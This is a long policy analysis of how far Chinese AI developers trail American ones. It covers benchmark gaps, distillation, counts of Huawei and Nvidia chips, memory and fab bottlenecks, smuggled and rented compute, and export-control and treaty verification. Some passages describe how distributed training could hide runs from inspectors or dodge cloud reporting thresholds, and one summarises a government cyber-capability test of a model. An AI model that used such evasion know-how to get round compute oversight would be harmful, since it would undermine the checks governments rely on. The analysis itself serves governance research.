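V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by much more in some subjects than in others. It solved 96–97% of the problems on three mathematics competitions, close to GPT-5.5's 96–100%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of hard computer-security challenges, V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. CAISI chose its tests before seeing results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up. But outsiders cannot rerun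 the private tests, and CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the results.

*How far behind are open models?*, an independent comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, supports this. Using 17 benchmarks, it estimates that open models are 8–10 months behind on private tests but only 4–6 months on public ones. Developers can tune a model towards public tests, deliberately or not, and the questions may end up in its training text.

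Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot released K3 with results on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). SemiAnalysis adds that each benchmark is useful only for a limited time. As scores near the maximum, a fixed set of tests will show a shrinking gap between models even if the real gap is constant.

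The gap is widest in computer security, one of the fields that most worries governments. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the British and American institutes in July. Given 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target. The strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 attack steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. In one of ten attempts it completed the whole attack, which only four closed models had done before. A developer with restricted access to chips had thus reached a fixed level of dangerous capability, though not reliably.

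### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In the simplest version, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer gets good reasoning to imitate without generating and discarding thousands of failed attempts. The stronger model's owner has already done that computation, so distillation lets the developer benefit indirectly from the owner's chips.

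Developers routinely distil their own models. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding and then merged them. The combined model wrote answers, and training moved its probabilities for each token towards those of the relevant specialist. This method requires the specialist's probability for every possible token, which closed services do not normally give their customers. Distilling a competitor's model is therefore cruder, but it can save a lot of work.

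Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder links that accusation to K3's poor results in computer security. The link is plausible, because American companies block most requests for attack code, so a competitor could learn much less about writing it from their models' answers than about ordinary programming. Another possible explanation is that Moonshot spent less effort on security, so K3's uneven skill is a possible sign of distillation but not proof.

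Moonshot attributes K3's progress to its own inventions, including a new optimiser and a form of attention that needs less computation. According to the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), American companies strengthened their defences against distillation in autumn 2026, and for about two months Chinese laboratories released only small, fast models. Many people took this as confirmation that Chinese progress had depended on copying. 佘 considers K3.1 Pro the obvious counterexample because Moonshot improved the model after the defences went up.

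K3.1 Pro is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because all of its gains came from post-training. Another model's answers are most useful at that stage, and Moonshot could have collected them before the defences were in place. A new model pretrained and post-trained entirely after the summer of 2026 would be a better test.

Distillation also limits what can be inferred from the lag. A developer that depends on a competitor's outputs cannot overtake that competitor through distillation, however many chips it has. Heavy distillation would be expected to produce a short, stable lag, but so would shared methods and a modest shortage of compute.

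### Signs of shortage

A lack of chips should show first in serving. The Chinese record has many such signs, though most have more than one explanation.

- In a July 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was.
- In February 2025, shortly after R1 made it famous, DeepSeek stopped selling credit for its programming interface for nearly three weeks because it lacked server capacity.
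- In January 2026 Zhipu cut the daily sale of new subscriptions to its coding service to a fifth after demand outgrew its capacity.
- In November 2026 DeepSeek limited free users, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻.

American companies also ration popular services, so a single outage or limit proves little. Prices are also mixed evidence of a chip shortage. According to 虎嗅, a million tokens of input plus a million of output cost $12 on K3.1 Pro, which is 16 times the off-peak price of DeepSeek's updated V4.1 Flash and eight times its peak price. DeepSeek thus doubles its price at peak times, as a company with full machines would. But CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and a company desperately short of chips would have little reason to undercut its competitors.

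DeepSeek's move to Ascend chips may ease the shortage in training as well. 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) summarises research by Chinese brokers, who expect companies to serve users on Ascend chips and so free their Nvidia chips for training. Brokers have an interest in promoting shares, but their reasoning is sound because older chips with plenty of memory are at the smallest disadvantage when serving users.

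### Did the controls fail or work?

Strong Chinese models seem to show that the controls failed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reflected this impression when K3 appeared, citing tests by the evaluator Arena in which K3 beat Fable 5 at building web pages. Until then, estimates that Chinese models lagged by six to twelve months had reassured American officials. On this reading, the controls pushed Chinese engineers towards efficient methods and gave Huawei its best customers, without preserving the American lead.

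On the opposite reading, Chinese developers might have matched American laboratories outright with as many chips, because they already match them at equal compute. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, each doubling of training compute is worth about two and a half months of progress. V4-Pro was trained with 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventh of the estimate for GPT-5, which implies a lag of about seven months. That equals the average lag Epoch AI has found for Chinese models since 2023.

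The agreement is partly luck, because the GPT-5 figure is speculative. It shows only that a compute shortfall could explain the whole lag, not that export controls caused the shortfall. Chinese companies have smaller budgets and might have bought fewer chips anyway. K3.1 Pro fits this account badly, because its 64-day lag would correspond to a shortfall of less than twofold. Either Moonshot had much more compute than DeepSeek, or distillation, better methods or benchmarks that overstated the model's ability made up the difference.

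The two readings are also based on different standards of success. The controls have failed if the goal was to keep a given capability out of China for years, because Chinese developers have matched almost every level reached on general benchmarks within about a year. If the goal was to slow Chinese developers, the controls may well have delayed them by several months, and have probably hindered Chinese companies more in serving models than in training them.

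Developments in 2027 could show which reading is right. The November 2026 rule requires data centres that already serve Chinese companies to obtain licences by about mid-February 2027. If rented chips supplied much of the computing power, developers that relied on them should fall further behind on private tests over the following year, while those with their own chips should not. An unchanged gap would suggest that chips were not the main limit, or that developers had replaced the rented ones from other sources.

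Comparing developers would also help show how much access to chips matters. GLM-5, from blacklisted Zhipu, scored 146.6 on Epoch AI's index in February 2026, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed ten months earlier. The best models from Moonshot, which can buy chips more freely, were closer to the frontier. If companies with freer access are closer to the frontier across a large sample, after allowing for their budgets, then access matters. It matters less if unrestricted developers such as Amazon remain as far behind as restricted ones.

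The most direct test would be a pretraining run of at least 10²⁵ operations on chips made entirely in China, with the number of chips, running time and failures documented. A developer that did this without access to American models' outputs, and whose model scored within a few months of the frontier on private benchmarks, would have escaped the chokepoint in training. The DeepSeek figures of December 2026 cover only serving.

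## Counts of chips made, imported and rented

Chinese developers have had enough chips for training runs of around 10²⁵ operations, but the size of those runs doesn't show how many chips they own in total. Companies rarely disclose that number, and China publishes an official total without listing the chips it includes. Analysts make estimates from data on factories and sales, trade records and satellite images, and their results can differ severalfold.

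### How analysts count chips

Most counts use H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines the unit as a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. This measure leaves out memory and software, so it overstates how well Huawei's chips perform in training and understates how well chips with a lot of memory generate text.

For a chipmaker, the basic calculation starts with wafers:

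chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

Yield, the share of dies that work, is the least certain number in this calculation. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 140 of the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre dies, and each chip needs two. If 35% of the dies work, as the defect rate in the earlier illustration implies, one wafer gives about 24 chips. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites yield estimates of 5% to 20% for Ascend chips, compared with a likely 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell. At 5%, the same wafer gives three or four chips.

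Dividing revenue by the average price per chip gives a second estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. At the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for an Ascend 950DT, $12 billion would come from 600,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, which is based on memory supply, is 1.5 million. The two estimates match only if the average chip sells for about $8,000. Cheaper models would explain part of the difference, and chips that Huawei installs in its own data centres may not be recorded as sales.

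Customs records give the declared value of legal imports, but they miss smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment, which analysts use to estimate a site's electric power and, from that, its number of chips.

Totals for whole countries are even less precise. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, note that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ 15-fold. Their own count of more than 1,000 facilities comes to over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States at the end of 2026. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reports a claim by Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering that China has 21% of the world's computing capacity and the United States 46%. The gigawatt figures include ordinary servers, and the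 percentages apparently do too, so neither is a good measure of AI chips.

### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

The most detailed recent estimate, from Epoch AI, puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's at 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is on average more than six times as fast. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put the combined gap at roughly 25 times. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favourable to Huawei, its output in H100-equivalents is only 6% of Nvidia's.

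In June 2026 David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who favours tighter controls, gave a Senate committee a lower estimate. He said Huawei would probably make 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents that year, against 6.89 million from the United States (Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*). The 6.89 million covers all American chip designers, including Google and Amazon, not just Nvidia. Feith took the numbers from an October 2025 report by the Institute for Progress, which combines two older forecasts. SemiAnalysis expected manufacturing bottlenecks to cut Huawei's output from 146,000 in 2025 to 62,000 in 2026, while Bloomberg expected it to rise from 95,000 to 160,000.

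| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Compared with | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, cited in October 2025 | 62,000 B300-equivalents | 6.89 million, all US designers | 0.9% |
| Bloomberg, cited in October 2025 | 160,000 B300-equivalents | 6.89 million, all US designers | 2.3% |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 880,000 H100-equivalents | 23 million, Nvidia | 3.8% |
| Epoch AI, using only Chinese-made HBM | about 120,000 H100-equivalents | 23 million, Nvidia | 0.5% |

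Part of the disagreement comes from the unit. The Institute for Progress counts five Ascend 910Cs as one B300, probably because it uses the B300's speed on 4-bit numbers, which the 910C doesn't support. On 8-bit numbers, one B300 equals about 3.3 910Cs, based on Epoch AI's figures. Measured that way, Huawei's output is 1.4% to 3.5% of American output in the older forecasts.

The rest comes from the Ascend 950PR, which doesn't use high-bandwidth memory and which the older forecasts probably left out. It accounts for half of Epoch AI's 1.5 million units. Excluding this chip, Huawei's output falls to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 130,000 of the Institute for Progress' B300-equivalents, well inside the range that Feith quoted. That range was reasonable in 2025 but is now too low, though the conclusion that Huawei makes a few per cent of what American firms make still holds.

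The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) gives a rough estimate of the world total. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes 52% of the world's HBM in 2026. If every other designer got as much speed from each gigabyte as Nvidia does, the world would make about 44 million H100-equivalents this year. Most get less, so the true total is probably between 23 and 44 million, and Huawei's share between 2% and 4%. Other Chinese designers together make half as much as Huawei, according to an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that the Institute for Progress cites.

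### Memory as the bottleneck

Epoch AI builds its estimate by adding up the several sources of memory for Huawei's chips. The last column below uses the chips' announced speeds and reproduces Epoch AI's total.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 340,000 |
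| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Foreign HBM therefore still goes into more than 40% of Huawei's output, measured by speed. Most of it comes from a stockpile. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of 16 GB each before the American rule of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. If one package in five failed, Huawei had used about 7.6 million by the end of 2025 on 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it estimates that Huawei used smuggled memory in place of some of the stockpile in 2025. That estimate is speculative, since Epoch AI infers it from unusually high sales at memory distributors.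 It expects the stockpile to run out this year.

Chinese factories will have to replace this supply. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, had set aside only 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis' forecast that this will rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Press reports say that CXMT makes the recent HBM3E generation only on a small scale and that 20% to 30% of its output works, against about 70% at SK Hynix. At those yields, CXMT needs about 2 to 3.5 times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same amount of memory. Reported price rises for Ascend chips are also consistent with a shortage.

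Two separate estimates of Chinese HBM supply in 2026 roughly agree. The Institute for Progress expected enough for 275,000 Ascend 910Cs, or about 35 million GB. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 Ascend 950DTs requires 23 million GB. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets about three-quarters of CXMT's output, which implies a national supply of about 31 million GB.

From 2027 Huawei depends much more on how quickly CXMT improves. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. That is hardly more than it makes with HBM from all sources this year, and about 1% of Nvidia's output. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM shrinks from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but its newer chips increase its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of HBM from 2.7 times to nine. The total gap between Nvidia and a Huawei limited to Chinese HBM therefore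 narrows only from about 200 times to 100.

In an optimistic case for 2030, China starts two million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, which would let Huawei make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

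The gap is smaller for memory-bound work. Huawei's chips in the table have a combined announced memory bandwidth equal to that of about 1.15 million H100s, or 5% to 6% of the bandwidth Nvidia ships this year. Chinese developers are therefore at a slightly smaller disadvantage in serving models than the usual unit suggests.

### SMIC's capacity without EUV

The wafer calculation also suggests that memory is the limit. Huawei's 1.07 million Ascend 950s need about 3,600 wafers a month if 35% of the dies work, 6,400 if 20% do, and more than 25,000 if only 5% do. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to raise its 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies that it started from about 20,000. Phone chips and other Chinese accelerators also use SMIC's capacity, but Huawei would run out of that capacity before it ran out of memory only if yields were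 near the bottom of the reported range.

SMIC plans to go much further, to half a million wafers a month by 2030. This looks ambitious, because Tom's Hardware puts this year's combined capacity at 22 nm and below, which includes much older processes, at 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month or somewhat higher.

Evidence that SMIC makes AI chips in volume is also recent. The Institute for Progress pointed out in October 2025 that every known teardown of an Ascend chip, including the 910C's, had found foreign dies and memory. According to Epoch AI, Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers in 2024 through another company. The output forecasts of 2025 were therefore based on models of factory capacity rather than on teardowns. SMIC's production of the 950PR on its N+3 process weakens this objection to the forecasts, but nobody outside China has measured the yield.

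SMIC will probably lack EUV machines for the rest of the decade. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made ones until after 2030, which would hold SMIC at the equivalent of 5 nm. Its next process, N+4, should fit only about 20% more transistors than N+3 into the same area. SMIC can go further with repeated exposures, but this reduces its output. It can still buy many other tools. Feith complains that Dutch and Japanese firms go on selling China large volumes of chipmaking equipment.

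To get around lithography limits, Huawei stacks two layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports that its first folded phone chip, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per area and uses 41% less power. Export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding two layers. But both layers have to work, so if 70% of small phone dies are good, about half of the two-layer stacks are. At the same defect rate, about one in a hundred stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would be good. Huawei doesn't plan a folded Ascend until 2030, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack much denser circuits in 2028.

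### Legal sales

Imports could change the totals far more quickly than Chinese factories can. By January 2026 Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s. The Institute for Progress compares that to the computing power of one laboratory the size of OpenAI. Since an H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, those orders equal more than twice Huawei's output for the year. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

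As of April, however, China had not received any H200s, according to Feith. American licensing terms were strict, and Beijing was discouraging purchases. In autumn 2025 Chinese regulators had barred companies from buying the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. Feith suggests that some officials want to force Chinese laboratories to use Huawei's chips, while others may be holding out for Blackwells or already getting better chips by other routes. A 2026 Tom's Hardware headline put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero.

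The H200 orders also compete with American orders for memory. The Institute for Progress estimates that, if the supply of HBM3E memory can't grow, every 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's faster B200s. The delayed B200s would have 1.7 times the processing power of the exported H200s.

### Rented and smuggled chips

Chips that Chinese users rent abroad may already provide more computing than Huawei does. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), on the Russian news site ServerNews, cites the South China Morning Post for an estimate that Chinese users have remote access to the equivalent of a million H100s this year and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast dates from October, before the November rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies. If the rule works, much of the expected growth will not happen.

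Estimates of smuggled chips are the most uncertain. Feith cites Epoch AI research that puts the number smuggled into China through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of about 660,000, or a third of China's total compute. This implies a national total of about two million at the end of 2025, a large share of which is missing from legal records.

Smuggling a small share of American chips matters because American output is so large. In the Institute for Progress' scenarios for 2026, the United States gets 31 times as much new computing power as China if China gets no American chips. If smugglers divert 4% of the chips that American firms make, the ratio falls to about 12. That 4% is about 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than the 167,000 projected for all Chinese factories. An error of two or three percentage points in the smuggling rate thus matters more than most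 errors in estimates of SMIC's yield.

China's official figures give a similar total. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) reports a government count of 2,185 EFLOPS (1 EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second) of AI computing at the end of June 2026, up 2.8-fold in a year. That equals about 2.2 million H100s if the count refers to 16-bit operations, or 1.1 million if it refers to 8-bit operations. If Chinese developers' own compute kept growing that fast and algorithmic efficiency tripled yearly, a tenfold compute shortfall would put them about 13 months behind by the earlier formula.

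Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has nine times as much AI compute as China. That gap is much smaller than Huawei's 25-fold deficit against Nvidia, as one would expect if foreign chips make up most of China's stock. The US lead in chips that each country could make without the other's suppliers is several times larger than its lead in chips now in use.

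### Horinger and Colossus 2

Satellite images allow a check on one site. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is among the largest AI data centres in China, and Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, worked out its computing power in several steps:

1. They counted the cooling units on each roof and estimated how much heat they could remove. One zone had few, so they assumed it held no powerful AI chips and left it out.
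2. The other four buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
3. They looked for signs of use, such as water vapour above cooling towers and coloured ghosts in the images, which show that fans are turning. Three buildings were running.
4. They filled those three with the chips that Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

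Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, with a range of about 3% to 12% across the interval.

The site grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI expects the fourth building to start operating around 22 December 2026, which would bring the site to 104,000. After that, the only new building under construction would raise the total to 141,000 in early 2028. Horinger would then have only an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity, even if Colossus 2 stopped growing.

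A site of this size is enough for a large training run. If its 81,000 H100-equivalents trained one model for 90 days at 35% of peak speed, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. However, Horinger serves many customers, and Huawei's chips may not reach 35% at that scale.

### Dividing a limited stock

A tenfold or twentyfold shortage of chips affects some uses much more than others. Suppose a leading developer has a million H100-equivalents, slightly less than Colossus 2, and a restricted one has 100,000, about what Horinger will have with its fourth building. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research rather than for training or running its public models. We therefore assume the leader uses half its chips for experiments, 10% for final training runs and 40% for serving users. Only the share for experiments is based on evidence.

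| Use over a year | Leader, 1,000,000 | Restricted, same shares | Restricted, more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of 10²⁶ operations | 100,000 chips, 11 runs | 10,000 chips, 1 run | 40,000 chips, 4 runs |
| Month-long experiments on 1,000 chips | 500,000 chips, 6,000 experiments | 50,000 chips, 600 experiments | 20,000 chips, 240 experiments |
| Moderate users of coding agents | 400,000 chips, 23 million users | 40,000 chips, 2.3 million users | 40,000 chips, 2.3 million users |

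The training row assumes that chips run at 35% of peak speed. The experiments are the size that Barnett's trend predicts for a typical algorithmic innovation in 2028. The user numbers come from the earlier estimate of about 96 Nvidia racks per million moderate users, with no allowance for busy hours.

A single training run of 10²⁶ operations uses 9% of the restricted developer's annual computing capacity. The developer can match the leader on one model of that size, or even four, by running fewer experiments. It then tests 240 ideas a year while the leader tests 6,000, so it has to rely on methods that others publish. With 50,000 chips, one-twentieth as many as the leader has, the same run uses 18% of its annual capacity. If the developer also divided its computing among uses as the leader does, the run would last 22 months, and better methods would make the model out of date before it was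 finished.

Reallocating chips does less to close the gap in serving users. Moving the 20,000 chips left for experiments to users would add only about 1.1 million people, and the leader would still serve nearly seven times as many. If users work with agents as heavily as some of Apple's engineers are reportedly allowed to, the 40,000 chips would serve about 90,000 people. The same chips could serve several hundred million people using ordinary chat.

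All of this depends on how large frontier runs are and how close the chips come to their peak speed. If the best models needed 10²⁷ operations, one run would take 92% of the restricted developer's year, and with the twentyfold shortage it would take nearly two years. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations is therefore at least as important to the case for escape as any count of Chinese chips. If Ascends reached only 20% of their peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 16% of the year instead of 9%.

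Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its compute, whereas the United States could not. On the larger reading of the official figure, half of China's AI computing in mid-2026 was about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, as much as Colossus 2. The government could in principle assign that half to one project, but the chips are spread across many sites and come from several makers, and no large pretraining run has yet combined different makes. During the run, the companies that normally use those chips would have to cut their services or rent more capacity abroad.

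## Policy analyses of controls on chip supply

China's stock of AI chips, perhaps a ninth of America's, is too small for some uses of AI but large enough for others. Whether the controls that keep it small do more good than harm depends on what a government wants from them, so analysts who assume different aims can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

### Four aims for one set of controls

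A government might restrict chips to slow a rival country, to slow AI development everywhere, to verify an international limit on training, or to keep dangerous abilities away from small groups such as criminals and terrorists. American policy has mostly aimed to slow China.

When everyone has access to the same algorithmic progress, a rival with fewer chips stays about as far behind as before, so controls meant to slow that rival keep working. But the progress also brings a group with a few hundred chips closer to any given level of capability, including dangerous levels.

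To slow the whole frontier, a government would have to limit chips for its own developers too. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods supply more than half of the frontier's yearly progress. On that estimate, freezing compute would cut the pace by a little under half, or by more if new methods need ever larger experiments. A country that did this alone would soon lose its lead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Controls that keep a rival further behind would give a cautious leading country more time.

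An inspector verifying a limit has to find every project above it, so one hidden cluster matters even if it holds a tiny share of the world's chips. Distributed training doesn't give a rival more chips, but it can hide a training run from inspectors by dividing it among sites too small to notice.

Older chips mostly help large states, which can pay for the extra power, space and staff. Clusters of older chips are also bigger, which makes an inspector's work easier. Inference scaling helps a small group with one valuable problem more than a country that wants to serve its whole economy.

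### Tools, chips and memory

Controls on chipmaking tools are the hardest to get around. Better algorithms, distributed training and inference scaling change what a developer gets from its chips, but they don't help a factory make chips without EUV machines. Using older nodes weakens these controls, but Huawei's output in 2026 is only about 4% of Nvidia's.

These controls also need allies' cooperation, because foreign suppliers can replace American ones when American rules are stricter than their own. *Beyond Chips*, by the Washington policy institute American Action Forum, attributes 41% of the value added in chipmaking equipment to the United States and 24% each to Europe and Japan. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would encourage allies to adopt similar restrictions and would stop restricted companies from buying through subsidiaries.

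Controls on finished chips are easier to get around because lawmakers have to choose which chip properties to limit. For example, limits on arithmetic speed alone allowed sales of the H20, which has fast memory. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) suggest also considering memory speed and the links between chips inside a server. Low-communication training reduces traffic between sites, but each site still needs fast links between its own chips.

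Better algorithms weaken controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by reducing how much memory models need, as DeepSeek V4 does by compressing its context. Developers can also process prompts on chips with cheaper memory. Neither method helps much with training or removes the need for HBM to serve large models quickly.

### Rented compute and registered clusters

Distributed training is the main threat to controls on rented compute. A site at the November 2026 rule's threshold of about 760 H100s, running for 90 days at 35% of peak speed, performs about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. If the rule did not count such sites as linked, a Chinese developer could match the pretraining of DeepSeek V4-Pro in that time with seven or eight of them, even with the losses researchers have measured in distributed runs.

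Kryś and colleagues call splitting a training run among cloud companies "compute structuring", by analogy with customers who split bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. A cloud company might notice it from how much data a cluster sends and to which addresses. But INTELLECT-1's machines exchanged data only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could stretch or disguise the pattern. Each company also sees only its own part of the run, so detection requires competing companies to share information.

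Inference scaling also weakens this control, because a single Nvidia rack is enough to work on a few hard problems but falls well below the threshold.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required cloud companies to report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. The computing threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, so companies would not have had to report a cluster of 37,000, which is enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A developer using low-communication training could also have avoided the requirement by using slower networking.

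A treaty would need a much lower limit, and inspectors would have to find unregistered clusters. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out how small a cluster can be before detection fails. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 H100s needs only the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

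The 10-megawatt limit is based on that single test, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a site that its developer deliberately hides may be harder to find than those in the test, whose owners were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million AI chips have no known owner.

Algorithmic progress makes chip controls less effective every year by reducing the number of chips a given capability requires. If a dangerous capability takes 10,000 H100s today, it will take 1,000 in 15 to 25 months and about 100, few enough to fit in a shipping container, in 31 to 50 months, assuming algorithmic efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year.

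Koopmanschap and Barten find that the other two parts of verification remain much more workable when the limit on training is low. Inspectors can watch known data centres chip by chip whatever the limit is, and governments can follow new chips from the few factories that make them. If governments tracked all new chips, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Concentration in chipmaking therefore supports verification even under a low limit. The study covers only technical feasibility, not law, cost or how the United States and China would check each other.

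### Thresholds on training compute

A training-compute threshold determines which models are subject to duties, based on the number of operations used to train them. The last column below gives the number of H100s that would reach each threshold in 90 days at 35% of peak speed.

| Threshold | Rule or proposal | Consequence | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53, in force | Published safety plans and incident reports | 37,000 |
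| 10²⁶ | US Executive Order 14110, revoked | Reports to the government | 37,000 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act, in force | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to assess and reduce it and to report serious incidents | 3,700 |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's proposed agreement | Ban | 370 |
| 10²² | MIRI's proposed agreement | Approval and monitoring | 4 |

Other proposals set widely different thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten list two that would ban runs above 10²⁷ operations and require licenses for those above 10²⁵, and one that would ban runs above 10²⁵. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) includes proposals with thresholds as low as 10²¹.

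An inspector using satellite images could probably spot a single site large enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, but would probably miss one large enough for 10²⁵. Existing laws don't depend on such searches, because developers report their own figures. Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the United States has built an independent way to check those figures.

Scher and colleagues set their ban at 10²⁴ operations because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes, and a limit that is too high could be disastrous. They also limit unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. One such cluster would need nearly six years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but 24 of them, joined by low-communication training, could do it in 90 days.

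Algorithmic progress has already undercut the lower thresholds. DeepSeek V4-Pro's pretraining stayed just under the EU's threshold, though later training may have pushed the model over it. If Magic's reported fiftyfold saving on that model's pretraining holds up, a developer could build a strong 2026 base model with about 2 × 10²³ operations, a fifth of the level at which MIRI would ban training. The training run would still need approval under MIRI's proposal because it exceeds 10²² operations.

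Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ operations because frontier runs keep growing. But Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the higher threshold would miss them.

Inference scaling weakens thresholds because none of these laws counts the operations a model uses after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that normally takes 10²⁶ training operations but could take 10²⁴ if the model sampled many answers or reasoned for longer. Measurements support savings that large only for problems whose answers are easy to check.

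### *The Closing Window*

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett asks whether governments that later decide to restrain AI will still be able to. He assumes a system like MIRI's agreement, which he also worked on. Governments would ban training above a threshold, move all larger clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and verify each other's compliance. People could keep using existing models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous.

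Algorithmic progress erodes this system in two ways:

- Dangerous models come to need less compute than the threshold allows, so governments have to lower it.
- Developers can eventually train such models on clusters too small to monitor.

Barnett cites estimates of progress ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. He thinks compute-based control would probably become infeasible if progress did not slow, for example once a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

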